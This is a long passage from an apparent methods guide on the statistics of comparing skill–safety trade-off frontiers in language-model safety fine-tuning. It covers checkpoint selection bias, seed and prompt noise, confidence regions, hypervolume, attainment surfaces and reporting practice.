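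Together these two effects can be large. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, which had 173 entries and 500 software tasks. If all the entries were equally good and their errors independent, the winner's score would be nearly 5 points too high. They estimate the actual bias at 0.9 points, which is still larger than seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025. Across 14 leaderboards, their estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the two highest came from tests with only 50 tasks. Halving the bias takes about four times as many tasks.

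### Lucky prompts and lucky seeds

A checkpoint can score best because the test prompts happened to suit it, or because its training run really turned out well. Suppose a team trains method C 20 times at one setting. The true rate averages 12% with a standard deviation of 3 points between runs, and the prompts add a standard error of 1.6 points. Each measured rate then has a standard deviation of 3.4 points, and the lowest of the 20 measured rates is about 5.7% on average.

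On new prompts, that checkpoint would score about 7.1%. This is 1.4 points higher than its original score, which benefited from a lucky set of test prompts. The checkpoint is still about 5 points safer than a typical run, and a company that ships it keeps that benefit. But a reader who trains method C once should expect 12%. Testing on more prompts would remove the luck that comes from the prompts, but not the luck that comes from the training seed.

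Reporting the best result favors methods whose results vary more between runs, even when every method gets the same number of tries. In repeated runs by Nguyen and colleagues, RepNoise had the best single run after 20 passes through the harmful data but a worse average than BECON.

### Frontiers keep the lucky points

Drawing a frontier also selects the best checkpoints. If 20 checkpoints have the same true skill and safety, with independent errors on both axes, an average of 3.6 of them (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/20) will be non-dominated. These will appear to form a trade-off curve even though there is no real trade-off. On average, the safest point's measured safety will be 1.87 standard errors too high, and the most skilful point's measured skill will be too high by the same number of standard errors.

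Adding trials can never shrink a frontier on the data used to draw it, but any growth may not carry over to new data. *Mind the Gap* (Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues, 2022) tuned two simple classifiers on credit data and measured each precision–recall frontier by its hypervolume, the area between the frontier and a fixed reference point. For the linear classifier, going from 200 to 500 trials slightly raised the hypervolume on the validation data, which had determined the frontier, but lowered it on the test data.

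Some of the chosen points were dominated on the test data. Dropping them and drawing a new frontier would select a second time and bring the bias back. A user who had only the validation scores might have picked one of the dropped points. Feurer and colleagues therefore draw an optimistic frontier from the chosen points that were not dominated on the test data and a pessimistic one from those that did worst. For the other classifier, a random forest, the two frontiers differed by 10% in hypervolume after 500 trials. Branke (2023), in *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise*, likewise argues that an evaluation has to count the user's mistaken choices.

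### How much of SafeLoRA's advantage is selection?

Vishnubhotla and colleagues chose each checkpoint they reported from 20 candidates. They selected plain LoRA checkpoints by accuracy and SafeLoRA checkpoints by either accuracy or safety. Selecting by safety raises the reported safety score of the safest SafeLoRA checkpoint, an advantage the LoRA checkpoint doesn't get, and there is no "safest LoRA" row to compare it with.

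The table shows how many points lower SafeLoRA's harmful-response rate was than LoRA's. The middle column shows how much choosing the lowest of 20 equally safe checkpoints would reduce the measured rate on average, assuming 1,840 prompts and independent errors. This estimate is on the high side, because shared errors and real differences between checkpoints would both reduce it. The table leaves out ARC, where the judge labelled many single-letter answers harmful.

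| Task and model | Safest SafeLoRA | Possible bonus | Most accurate SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 1B | 5.5 | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| GSM8K, Llama 8B | 4.4 | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| GSM8K, Qwen 4B | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| GSM8K, Qwen 8B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Science10k, Llama 1B | 4.8 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Science10k, Llama 8B | 0.3 | 1.1 | −3.1 |
| Science10k, Qwen 4B | 5.8 | 1.2 | 5.8 |
| Science10k, Qwen 8B | −0.9 | 1.3 | −4.0 |
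| BoolQ, Llama 1B | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| BoolQ, Llama 8B | 0.7 | 1.3 | −2.2 |
| BoolQ, Qwen 4B | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| BoolQ, Qwen 8B | 0.6 | 1.2 | −1.1 |
| Average | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

Five of the gaps in the first column are 4.4 points or more. If the two methods were equally safe, the choice of prompts and checkpoint selection together would very rarely produce a gap above 3.5 points, so these five need another explanation. Those two effects could explain the other seven, though the two Qwen gaps on GSM8K are close to the 3.5-point limit.

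On average, SafeLoRA looks 2.5 points safer than LoRA when its checkpoint is chosen as the safest of 20, but only 0.7 points safer when both methods use their most accurate checkpoint. Selection bias can account for up to 1.2 of the 1.8 points between these results. The rest probably reflects settings that really were safer, though often with lower skill, and plain LoRA may have had such settings too.

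Selection also affects the skill axis, because Vishnubhotla and colleagues chose and scored the checkpoints on the same questions. On GSM8K's 1,319 questions, the highest-scoring of 20 equally accurate checkpoints would look up to 2.4 points better than it is. Even if LoRA and SafeLoRA were the same method, picking LoRA's checkpoint for skill and SafeLoRA's for safety would make LoRA look more skilful and SafeLoRA look safer, and the published table would show a trade-off that came entirely from the selection rule.

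On Science10k with the larger Qwen model, even the safest SafeLoRA checkpoint had a higher harmful-response rate than plain LoRA. Selecting the checkpoint favored SafeLoRA, so in this case the bias strengthens the published conclusion.

Lucky seeds are harder to rule out. The paper describes no repeated seeds, and the shaded bands in its plots show the spread across the four LoRA settings. Because the 20 checkpoints come from only four training runs, the expected gain from picking a lucky seed lies between the gain from picking the best of four and the gain from picking the best of 20. If the standard deviation between runs were 0.7 points, as for DACE, whose rates were similarly low, that gain would be 0.7 to 1.3 points, and the five large gaps would probably survive. With a standard deviation of 2 points, it would be 2.1 to 3.7 points, and none of the five gaps would be certain to survive.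 But the two methods share their training runs, so some of this luck cancels when the chosen checkpoints come from the same run.

A better comparison is the average difference between each SafeLoRA checkpoint and the LoRA checkpoint it came from, over all 20 pairs. This involves no selection and needs no new training.

### Removing the bias

The simplest remedy is to choose the checkpoint on a random half of the prompts and report its rate on the other half. Chang and colleagues used the same idea to find the prompts that broke a model most often, choosing them on half of the model's answers and scoring them on the rest. Splitting makes the reported rate less precise. At a rate of 12%, the standard error is 2.3 points with 200 prompts, compared with 1.6 with all 400. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results recovers much of the lost precision, although the two results may come from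 different checkpoints. For a frontier, the first half determines which points belong on it, and the second half supplies all of their scores.

If more prompts are available, it is better to compute the final score on a fresh set, which takes little extra compute because only the chosen checkpoints are run on it. The fresh set should not be tiny. When Hu and Tang scored a model's starting and final instructions on 64 unused questions, the average bias disappeared, but individual estimates of the gain were still off by about 6 points.

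A third option corrects the score without setting any prompts aside. Xu and colleagues repeatedly draw a smaller sample of m from the N test questions, pick the checkpoint that scores highest on that sample, and record how far its sample score exceeds its score on the full test. They average this excess, multiply it by √(m/N) and subtract the result from the reported score. In simulations modelled on SWE-bench Verified, the correction reduced the average overstatement of the winner's score from 1.41 points to 0.21. The typical error of a single score fell less, from 1.97 points to 1.55. The method requires results on every prompt for every checkpoint, including the checkpoints the team rejected.

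None of these remedies corrects for seed luck. To do that, the team has to retrain the chosen setting with new seeds and leave the original run out of the average, because luck partly explains why that run scored best. Five new runs of one setting take as much compute as single runs of five more settings. The team still has to test the retrained models on new prompts, since a setting that happened to suit the old prompts may suit them again.

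Fixing the settings in advance avoids both kinds of luck and takes no extra computing, but the fixed settings may suit one method better than another. The checkpoint is easy to choose in advance, at least for accuracy. In the experiments of Vishnubhotla and colleagues, the last pass through the data generally gave the most accurate model, so always taking the last checkpoint would have sacrificed little accuracy.

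If the team does tune, it should tune every method equally hard, because a badly tuned baseline can make another method look better than it is. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), the variant LoRA-GA scored 64.1% on GSM8K and plain LoRA scored 52.8% at a very low learning rate (the size of each training step). With a full search over learning rates, plain LoRA's best score was higher than that of most variants. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) also argues that plain LoRA may be good enough once each method has its own best settings. These results are about skill, but uneven tuning can distort comparisons of safety methods in the same way.

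Even with equal budgets, a comparison can favor the more popular method. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) points out that ten trials over a narrow, well-understood range of settings are worth more than ten over a wide one, and past experience with a popular method narrows its range without using up any trials. When budgets are unequal, a win by the method with fewer trials still holds, because giving it more trials would not have reversed the result.

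### Practitioners do pick the best checkpoint

The best checkpoint's score overstates its true safety, which is what the user gets. Many practitioners will object that this bias is harmless, because they too would train several models and ship the best. They are right that an average over all checkpoints, including the obviously bad ones, would understate what a careful user can get, but their winning score would also be too high.

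Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, distinguish two quantities. The first is the winning candidate's score on the available questions. The second is the average performance, on new questions, of the whole procedure of tuning with a given budget and deploying the result. Practitioners care about the second, which includes the selection of the best candidate.

One study compared ways of reporting the result of automatic prompt tuning, using 11 open models on mathematics and law questions. The winning score exceeded the study's reference value by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and the tuning program. Those figures overstate the bias because the reference value is close to the average candidate's score. It gives a candidate that scores 10 points higher only about 11% more weight. Another rule in the study gives a cleaner comparison,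 since it repeatedly picks the winner on part of the questions and scores it on the rest. The winning score exceeded the result from that rule by 0.7 to 0.9 points.

The result of such a procedure depends on how many models the user can afford to train. Dodge and colleagues therefore proposed reporting expected best performance as a curve over the number of trials, estimated from trials the team has already run. For a score where higher is better, the expected best of n trials is

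Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

where the sum runs over the observed scores v, and P is the share of trials at or below (or strictly below) v. The bracket is the probability that the best of n random draws equals v. For harmful-response rates, the same calculation applies to the lowest value.

Method C's five runs scored 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16%. Averaging the lowest rate over every subset of a given size gives an expected best of 12% for one run, 10% for two, 9% for three and 8% for all five. The formula of Dodge and colleagues gives 8.8% for five, because it can draw the same run twice. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that this formula makes results look too poor on average, found that its bootstrap intervals are unreliable, and derived an unbiased estimator. A curve based on five runs therefore deserves little trust near the five-run end.

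Both versions assume that the trials are independent random draws. This assumption fails if a researcher adjusted the settings by hand after each result. It also fails if five checkpoints of one run are counted as five trials instead of one. The curve also reflects luck with the particular prompts unless the team picks each subset's best trial on one half of the prompts and scores it on the other.

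The ranking of two methods can change along the curve. In one of Dodge and colleagues' examples, a simple text classifier scored higher than a neural network for budgets below ten trials and lower for larger ones. Likewise, a safety method with erratic runs could be the worse choice for a company that trains once but the better one for a company that can train 20 models and test them all. To use such a curve, readers have to know how many trials produced a published score, but only 10% of the 50 papers that Dodge and colleagues sampled from a 2018 language-technology conference gave the number.

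## Comparing two whole frontiers

A method that looks better at one setting may look worse at another, so researchers usually want to compare whole frontiers. Suppose the laboratory runs a new experiment that tests each method with three different shares of safety data, using five runs per setting. The table gives the average skill and safety scores.

| Share of safety data | Method A, skill / safety | Method B, skill / safety |
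|---|---|---|
| Low | 74 / 84 | 73 / 87 |
| Medium | 71 / 88 | 70 / 92 |
| High | 66 / 93 | 64 / 94 |

No point of either method dominates a point of the other, but a line through B's points lies above A's line at every skill level from 66 to 73. Most readers of the plot would conclude that B is better.

The calculations below assume that repeated runs at the same setting have a standard deviation of 2 points in safety and 1 point in skill. Published repeats make 2 points plausible for safety, though some spreads are smaller. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), five repeats of one training condition on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave refusal rates of 13% to 16% on 100 harmful prompts, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points.

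### One setting, two linked errors

Frontier plots usually show noise as a horizontal and a vertical error bar through each point, but these bars leave out the correlation between the two errors. *Multiobjective Optimization under Uncertainties using Conditional Pareto Fronts* (Trappler, Helbert and Le Riche, 2025) sketches two designs with the same average scores and the same spread on each axis. In the first, the scores tend to rise and fall together, so many of the repeated results dominate others. In the second, one score tends to rise when the other falls, so the repeated results look like a trade-off.

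Skill and safety moved together across three runs of DACE (correlation 0.92) and in opposite directions across three runs of MAGIC (−0.99), but three runs each are too few to establish either pattern.

A joint confidence region takes the correlation into account. Let a and b be the distances of a candidate true point from the measured average, in standard errors of skill and of safety, and let r be the correlation between the two errors. The region contains every candidate for which

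(a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²) ≤ c

This is an ellipse. When the standard errors and the correlation are known, c is 5.99 for 95% confidence. The correlation can change whether a candidate falls inside the ellipse, even when the error bars on each axis stay the same. For a candidate that is two standard errors better on both axes, the left side is 8/(1 + r). This is 4.2 when r = 0.9, which puts the candidate inside the ellipse, and 80 when r = −0.9, which puts it far outside.

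When the laboratory has to estimate the spread from R runs at one setting, c is 2(R − 1)/(R − 2) times the 95% point of an F distribution with 2 and R − 2 degrees of freedom. It is about 10 for ten runs, 25 for five and 798 for three, so an ellipse drawn from three runs is too large to be useful. With five runs, the ellipse around A's medium setting extends 2.3 points to each side in skill and 4.5 in safety. If all six settings are about equally noisy, the laboratory can pool their 30 runs into one estimate of the spread and correlation. Pooling reduces c to about 7, and the ellipse then extends 1.2 points to each side in skill and 2.4 in safety.

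The two scores are correlated mainly because a training seed can change both at once. The harmful prompts and the task questions are separate samples, so the errors from choosing them are usually unrelated. Including sampling error in the ellipse therefore increases the two variances but usually does not change the covariance.

### Many settings at once

A pointwise 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value of its own score, but the chance that all the intervals on a frontier contain their true values is lower. With two scores at each of six settings, twelve independent intervals would all contain their true values in only 54% of experiments.

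A simultaneous band contains the entire set of true values with 95% probability. The simplest one applies the Bonferroni correction to every interval, which makes it wider than necessary when the errors are correlated. The sup-t band uses the correlations to find a smaller multiplier for the standard errors. *Confidence Regions for Multiple Outcomes, Effect Modifiers, and Other Multiple Comparisons* (Zivich, Cole and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for computing it. A computer draws a random error for every estimate from a joint normal distribution with the estimated covariances, divides each error by its standard error and keeps the largest absolute value. After about 10,000 draws, the 95th percentile of those largest values is the multiplier for every interval.

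The gain from using sup-t instead of Bonferroni is small for a few weakly related scores and large for a curve. When Zivich and colleagues reanalysed an HIV drug trial with two outcomes, the multiplier was 2.24 for Bonferroni and 2.23 for sup-t. They then plotted how the drug's effect changed with patients' initial cell counts. For the same curve, the Bonferroni multiplier was 3.29 when they evaluated it at 50 points and 4.06 at 1,000 points, while the sup-t multiplier stayed at about 2.80. In *Calibrated Horizon-Weighted Local Projection Designs for Markov Switchbacks* (2026), which covers experiments that switch a treatment on and off, eight unadjusted 95% intervals covered the whole curve only 63–68% of the time. A multiplier of about 2.75 restored the coverage to 95%.

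Shaded areas around frontiers in published plots are often pointwise intervals, or just the range of the runs, but readers tend to treat them as bands for the whole curve. Requiring that two bands not overlap before concluding that the methods differ is too strict, as it is with single intervals. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, tentatively suggest a rule of thumb for simultaneous bands around tuning curves. The evidence for a difference is weak if one band excludes the other method's estimate, fair if each band excludes the other's estimate, and strong if the bands do not overlap. Each condition must hold over a nontrivial part of the curve.

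### Safety at matched skill

The most readable comparison is between the two methods' safety at a fixed skill level. The laboratory groups its runs into repeated frontiers, each with one run at every setting. On each frontier, it draws a straight line between the nearest points on either side of the chosen skill level and reads off the safety at that level. It then compares the five values for A with the five for B, treating each repeated frontier as one observation.

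At skill 70, the line between A's averages at (71, 88) and (66, 93) gives a safety of 89. B has a point at exactly 70, with a safety of 92, so B leads by 3 points.

The error in a value read off this way is roughly the safety error minus the slope of the line times the skill error. A's line has a slope of −1, so the two errors add. If a seed makes the model more cautious, so that it gains a point of safety and loses a point of skill, the matched-skill value does not change, so each run's skill and safety scores have to stay paired. The 95% interval for B's 3-point lead runs from 0.9 to 5.1 points if the correlation between the two errors is −0.5, from 0.3 to 5.7 if it is zero, and from −0.2 to 6.2 if it is 0.5.

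These intervals account only for variation between seeds. If the choice of harmful prompts adds a variance of 1 squared point to the gap, as in the earlier comparison of averages, the middle interval widens to about −0.3 to 6.3. The choice of task questions would widen it further.

B's lead is largest at skill 70, falling to 0.3 points at skill 66 and 1.7 at skill 73. A laboratory that picked 70 after looking at the plot needs a simultaneous band. With a Bonferroni correction for the eight whole-number skill levels from 66 to 73, the interval at 70 runs from −0.9 to 6.9, even without prompt error. A sup-t band would be narrower, but it would still include zero unless the gaps at different skill levels had nearly identical errors. Averaging the lead from 66 to 73 avoids having to pick a skill level. B's average lead is 1.9 points, with an interval from about 0 to 3.8 that accounts only for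 seed variance.

Interpolation assumes that some setting between the two would land on the line, which the laboratory can check by training one. Without interpolation, a user who needs a skill of at least 70 chooses between safety scores of 88 and 92, so B leads by 4 points. Corners in the curve cause a smaller problem. B's curve bends sharply at 70, so a run that falls short of that skill lowers the interpolated safety score more than a run that exceeds it by the same amount raises it. Over many single-run frontiers, the average lead at 70 would be about 0.4 points smaller than the lead calculated from the averages. The approach fails if the two methods' skill ranges do not overlap, because extending a line beyond the last point is guesswork.

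A company with a fixed safety limit can compare skill at that limit instead. If it accepts at most 10% harmful answers, A's best average point has a skill of 66 and B's has 70. *Risk-Controlling Model Selection via Guided Bayesian Optimization* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to check such limits for many candidates. The method uses one part of the data to find promising settings and the other part to test whether each setting meets the limits, with a correction for the number of tests. An earlier version, called Pareto Testing, uses the first part of the data to order the candidates. It tests the candidate that looks least risky first and stops at the first one that fails, which allows every test to use the full 5% level. The guarantee applies to the tested model on new data, so a company that retrains with the chosen setting has to test the new model again.

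### Frontiers between fairness and accuracy

Algorithmic fairness researchers have gone further than safety researchers in putting confidence intervals around a whole trade-off curve. *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (2024) estimates the lowest unfairness possible at each level of accuracy. Training a new model for every level would take a lot of compute, so the method trains one adjustable model that covers the curve. It then builds confidence intervals that account for the limited test data and for the model's failure to reach the true optimum.

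*Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) describes the frontier by its support function, which gives the best weighted sum of the two scores for every choice of weights. The paper uses this function to test hypotheses about the frontier, and estimates how far a given algorithm is from the frontier's fairest point. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) extends the tests and confidence sets to data in which outcomes are known only for selected people, as when a bank sees repayments only from applicants it approved.

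With equal weights on skill and safety, B's best point averages 81 and A's best 79.5. The methods tie for a user who values one point of skill as much as three points of safety. B is better for anyone who values skill less than that, and A for anyone who values it more. This comparison needs no interpolation or reference point, but it assumes that a point of safety is worth the same at 84% as at 94%. It also never selects a point in a dent in the frontier, though some users might prefer that point.

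The intervals in this literature measure how uncertain limited data leaves our estimate of the best trade-off that any algorithm in some class could achieve on a population. They don't measure variation between seeds. A skill–safety frontier describes what one training method produces, and two laboratories with unlimited test data would still get different frontiers from different seeds.

### Hypervolume

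Hypervolume reduces a frontier to a single number. The tester picks a reference point worse than every point on both frontiers and measures the area of all score pairs that are better than the reference point and no better than some point on the frontier. From the reference point (60, 80), A's area is a stack of three rectangles:

3 × 4 + 5 × 8 + 6 × 13 = 130

B's area is 3 × 7 + 6 × 12 + 4 × 14 = 149, so B leads by 19. To test the difference, the laboratory calculates one hypervolume for each repeated frontier and compares the two groups of five.

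The table shows the 95% intervals for B's lead on both measures. The intervals depend on the correlation between skill and safety errors, although the plotted error bars would be the same in all three rows.

| Correlation | Lead in safety at skill 70 | Lead in hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.9 to 5.1 | 0 to 38 |
| 0 | 0.3 to 5.7 | −5 to 43 |
| 0.5 | −0.2 to 6.2 | −9 to 47 |

Adding the prompt error widens the middle hypervolume interval to about −16 to 54. If the gap stayed at 3 points, increasing the prompts from 400 to 2,600 would shrink that error enough for the matched-skill interval to exclude zero with the existing 30 runs. The hypervolume interval would need about 11 runs per setting, or 66 in all, to exclude zero.

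The winner on hypervolume can depend on the reference point, which is a worse problem than noise. For these six points, B's lead equals the reference safety minus the reference skill minus 1. B leads by 19 from (60, 80), but A leads by 11 from (60, 50). A also leads from (0, 0), which many people would consider neutral, by 6,830 to 6,829. Lowering the reference safety favors A because it adds a strip as wide as each method's skill range, and A reaches one point further in skill. Lowering the reference skill favors B because it adds a strip as tall as each method's safety range, and B reaches one point higher in safety.

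Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues describe the usual reference point, the nadir, which combines the worst values on each axis. Here it would be (64, 84), and B would again lead by 19. But the nadir depends on which methods are compared. Adding a third method with a very safe point at a skill of 40 would move the nadir to (40, 84) and raise B's lead over A to 43, without any change to either method. It is better to fix the reference point in advance at the lowest skill and safety users would accept, and to repeat the calculation with one or two others.

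Changing the units of an axis does not affect the comparison if the reference point is converted too, since both areas scale by the same factor. A logarithmic axis does affect it. If the safety axis shows the logarithm of the harmful-response rate, with a reference rate of 20%, B's area is 22% larger than A's instead of 15%, because halving a low rate then counts as much as halving a high one.

Correlation can also shift the average hypervolume. Trappler (2026) shows in *Expected Hypervolume Maximization for Multiobjective Optimization Under Uncertainties* that positive covariance between a point's two scores increases the expected area, while positive covariance between certain scores of neighbouring points reduces it. Suppose the single-run errors in a point's two scores had a correlation of −0.5 for A and 0.5 for B, and errors at different settings were uncorrelated. B's average lead would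 then be 25 instead of 19, even though the average points are unchanged.

### What DPareto did and did not repeat

Privacy research has a worked example of testing hypervolumes. Differential privacy protects the people in a dataset by adding random noise during training, and a number called ε limits how much the result can reveal about any one person. More noise means a lower ε and usually a less accurate model. *Automatic Discovery of Privacy–Utility Pareto Fronts* (Avent, González and colleagues, 2020) introduces DPareto, a program that searches for the best settings. After each trial, DPareto fits a statistical model to the results so far and picks the next setting by how much that setting is likely to enlarge the hypervolume.

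"Automatic Discovery of Privacy–Utility Pareto Fronts" compared DPareto with random search on a task of predicting people's income. It split 5,000 random trials into 19 searches of 256 trials each and compared each search's hypervolume with DPareto's, using a reference point of ε = 10 and a 100% error rate. DPareto's hypervolume was larger by an average of 0.158, 0.439 and 0.282 on three kinds of model, and all three 95% intervals excluded zero. The paper reports every p-value as below 0.001, but the first interval, from 0.053 to 0.264, implies a p-value near 0.005.

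DPareto ran only once per model. Avent and colleagues treated its result as fixed because repeats would take a lot of computation and probably be almost identical. That may be right, since DPareto's search is random mainly in its starting points. But if DPareto's hypervolume varied between searches as much as random search's did, all three intervals would include zero. For the smallest of the three leads to remain significant, DPareto's standard deviation would have to be at most about a quarter of random search's. A safety paper that repeats the baseline many times but runs its own method once also leaves its own method's variance unmeasured.

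Avent and colleagues also trained each setting several times and drew three frontiers, from the average, best and worst accuracy at each setting. This quickly shows where results are unstable, and they found more variation at high privacy. But the best and worst frontiers are not confidence limits. The best frontier combines the most accurate run at every setting, which a single repeat would almost never produce, and it moves outward as more runs are added. Their problem is also easier in one respect, because a formula gives ε exactly and only the accuracy axis is noisy.

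### Attainment surfaces

The attainment function, a tool from stochastic multi-objective optimization (the study of random search methods with several goals), keeps the shape of the frontier. For any target, such as a skill of at least 70 and a safety of at least 90, it gives the probability that a repeated frontier contains at least one point that meets that target. A laboratory estimates this probability as the share of its repeated frontiers that reach the target. The 50% attainment surface joins the targets that half of the frontiers reach, and in two dimensions it is a staircase line. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Search-Based Software Engineering for Software Product Lines* (2014) compares this line to a median and the 25% and 75% lines to quartiles. *HW-GPT-Bench* (2024), which compares language-model designs by quality and hardware cost, uses these surfaces because drawing all the frontiers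 on top of one another doesn't show how they vary.

The next table gives the true attainment probabilities for A and B, assuming the averages in the example are correct and the errors are uncorrelated.

| Target, skill / safety | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 74 / 84 | 25% | 15% |
| 70 / 88 | 43% | 65% |
| 70 / 90 | 13% | 46% |
| 66 / 93 | 25% | 32% |

A laboratory that trains one model per setting is much more likely to reach 70/90 with B than with A. A is ahead only at the high-skill end. B is ahead even in the last row, although 66/93 is A's own average point and none of B's averages reaches it. To reach 66/93, A's high-safety run has to be at least average on both scores, which happens a quarter of the time. B's medium setting averages comfortably above 66 on skill and needs only one point more than its average on safety.

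This comparison needs many repeats, but no interpolation, reference point or exchange rate between skill and safety. If two of five frontiers reach a target, the Clopper–Pearson interval for the true share runs from 5% to 85%. Showing that two methods differ when one reaches a target chosen in advance 46% of the time and the other 13% takes about 26 complete frontiers per method, or 78 training runs at three settings per frontier. If the runs at different settings are independent, the laboratory can combine any run at one setting with any run at the others, so five runs at each of three settings give 125 possible frontiers. This makes the estimated surface smoother and somewhat more precise, but the data still come from 15 runs.

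Testing the whole surface requires a correction for testing many targets. *Demonstrating the Feasibility of Automatic Game Balancing* (2016) describes a test by Fonseca and colleagues that resembles the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two distributions. A simple version applies a permutation test to the largest difference between the two methods' attainment shares at any target, treating each repeated frontier as one observation. The frontiers must also contain the same number of settings, because a method with more settings has more chances to reach each target by luck.

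Some papers use "attainment function" for a different kind of uncertainty. *Stochastic Multi-objective Optimization on a Budget* (Pandita, Bilionis and colleagues, 2017) optimises steel-wire manufacturing with few simulations. Its attainment function gives the probability, given the data so far, that a target is achievable on average. As simulations accumulate, this probability approaches 0 or 1 everywhere except at the true frontier. An attainment function for repeated training still changes gradually between 0 and 1 however many runs the laboratory adds, because the next run will still vary. The paper also defines an average frontier as the attainment contour whose area equals the expected hypervolume. This definition would work equally well for summarising repeated runs.

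### Resampling runs and prompts together

The normal approximations used for A and B are convenient for planning. With real data, the two-level bootstrap works for all these measures. The laboratory resamples the runs separately at each setting, keeping each run's skill and safety together, and resamples the task questions separately from the harmful prompts. In each repetition, it averages the resampled runs at each setting and calculates the matched-skill lead, the hypervolume difference or any other measure.

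Related prompts still have to stay together, so *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), on multilingual safety training, draws each original request with all its translations and templated versions. If several points on a frontier are checkpoints of one run, the laboratory has to draw them together too, because a lucky seed will usually raise all their scores.

With five runs per setting, the bootstrap underestimates the run variance. The laboratory can offset this by multiplying each run's deviation from its setting's average by √(5/4) before resampling. For a sup-t band, it records the lead at every skill level in each draw, finds the draw's largest standardised error, and takes the multiplier from the distribution of those errors.

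*SafeEvo* (2026) has most of the necessary data but treats the two sources of error separately. It trains each condition with four seeds and reports the average attack success. It then bootstraps the 159 HarmBench prompts to get an interval for the difference between tuning a selected part of the model and tuning a random part of the same width. This interval accounts for variation across prompts but not across seeds.

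### The chance of true dominance

In the example, neither method has a point that dominates one of the other's, but that observation is uncertain. At the medium settings, B is 4 points safer and 1 point less skilful. With five runs each, the skill difference has a standard error of 0.63 points. If all true values were equally likely beforehand, there would be about a 6% chance that B's true average is higher on both scores. If the choice of task questions adds a standard error of 1 point, the chance rises to 20%.

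Other pairs are closer. B's low setting scores 2 points higher on skill than A's medium setting and 1 point lower on safety, so it has a 21% chance of truly dominating if we count only run noise. The chance is the same for B's medium setting against A's high setting, and for A's high setting against B's high setting. Across all pairs, there is only about a 40% chance that no point truly dominates a point from the other method, so the laboratory should not report "neither method dominates" as a finding.

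The laboratory can get similar figures from a bootstrap by counting the draws in which one average dominates the other. Trappler notes that some researchers in multi-objective optimization count one option as better only when the probability of dominance exceeds a threshold. A conventional test of one pair chosen in advance requires both scores to be significantly higher, each in a one-sided test at the 5% level. Testing two scores this way requires no correction, and no pair in the example passes.

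The chance that a new run of B dominates a new run of A is a separate quantity, and for the medium settings it is 22%. More runs would make this estimate more precise but would not push it towards 0 or 100%.

### Few examples for language-model safety

Whole-frontier comparisons with a measure of error are rare in work on language-model safety, and the two closest examples did not repeat the training.

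In *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing*, Tran, Wachi and colleagues (2025) compared hypervolumes. They found that safety training makes a model favour words such as "sorry" and "cannot" even after random text. Their method, TSDI, estimates this bias and subtracts it as the model generates text. They applied TSDI to 12 models with different training lengths and penalties for drifting from the starting model, and plotted helpfulness against safety. For prompts about adult content, the hypervolume rose from 0.846 to 0.931, with a standard deviation of 0.011 over three seeds.

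The seeds changed only the TSDI step, which uses random text, and the 12 trained models stayed the same. The result is good evidence that TSDI improves these models, but it doesn't show how much the gain would vary with newly trained ones.

Tran and colleagues rescaled both scores to run from 0 to 1. In the security threats category, the hypervolume without TSDI also varied by about 0.003 between seeds, although those models had not changed. This is probably because the rescaling used the range of both groups, so a change in the TSDI scores moved the axes for the other group too. The printed reference point is also doubtful. With 12 models, it would be 11/12 on each axis, which limits the area to 0.84, but nearly all the published values are larger and some exceed 1. They probably used a reference point just outside the range of the scores.

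Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, tested how stable the frontier's membership is. They studied ways to shorten the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and plotted safety against reasoning length. For Qwen3-8B and five versions with shortened reasoning, they resampled the test prompts 10,000 times, using the same sample for every model, and recomputed the frontier each time. On the 400 HarmBench prompts, the original model stayed on the frontier in 91.2% of samples and a version called TokenSkip in 99.8%. The exact set of frontier models reappeared in only 30.8%, because other models sometimes joined it. Zeng and colleagues therefore advise readers to treat the plotted frontier as an estimate.

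Those percentages measure how stable the frontier is under new prompts, not the probability that a model truly belongs on it. The bootstrap also uses only one fixed checkpoint of each model. TokenSkip scored 65.3% on safety and another version scored 65.0%, a difference of one prompt in 400, so even the stable members of the frontier might change places if the models were retrained.

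## Reporting a frontier and checking a published one

Readers could work out most of the uncertainty in a published frontier if the paper reported a few more numbers. Another team needs the same numbers to add its own method to the plot without rerunning the original experiments.

### What to report

The most useful thing to report is a table with the skill and safety scores of every run, including runs at dominated settings, which could move onto the frontier with new seeds or prompts. Averages with error bars don't show how the two scores vary together, which matters for confidence ellipses and for comparisons at matched skill. The report should also state what the seed controlled, such as the order of examples, the adapter's starting weights or the sampling of answers, so that readers can tell whether the runs were independent draws.

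For each harmful prompt, the team should publish the wording and the label that each run's answer received. A newcomer can then make the more precise prompt-by-prompt comparison. The answers are also useful, because another team can rescore them with a newer judge, but some are dangerous. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (2026) advises against publishing jailbreak methods and hazardous test items, and suggests sharing them only with trusted parties. Teams can treat harmful answers the same way. The labels alone are enough for every paired test and give an attacker little help.

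Decoding settings include the temperature, the length limit, the system prompt and the software or company that ran the model. Two providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, according to *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. For the judge, the report needs the exact version, its instructions and the results of a hand audit for each method.

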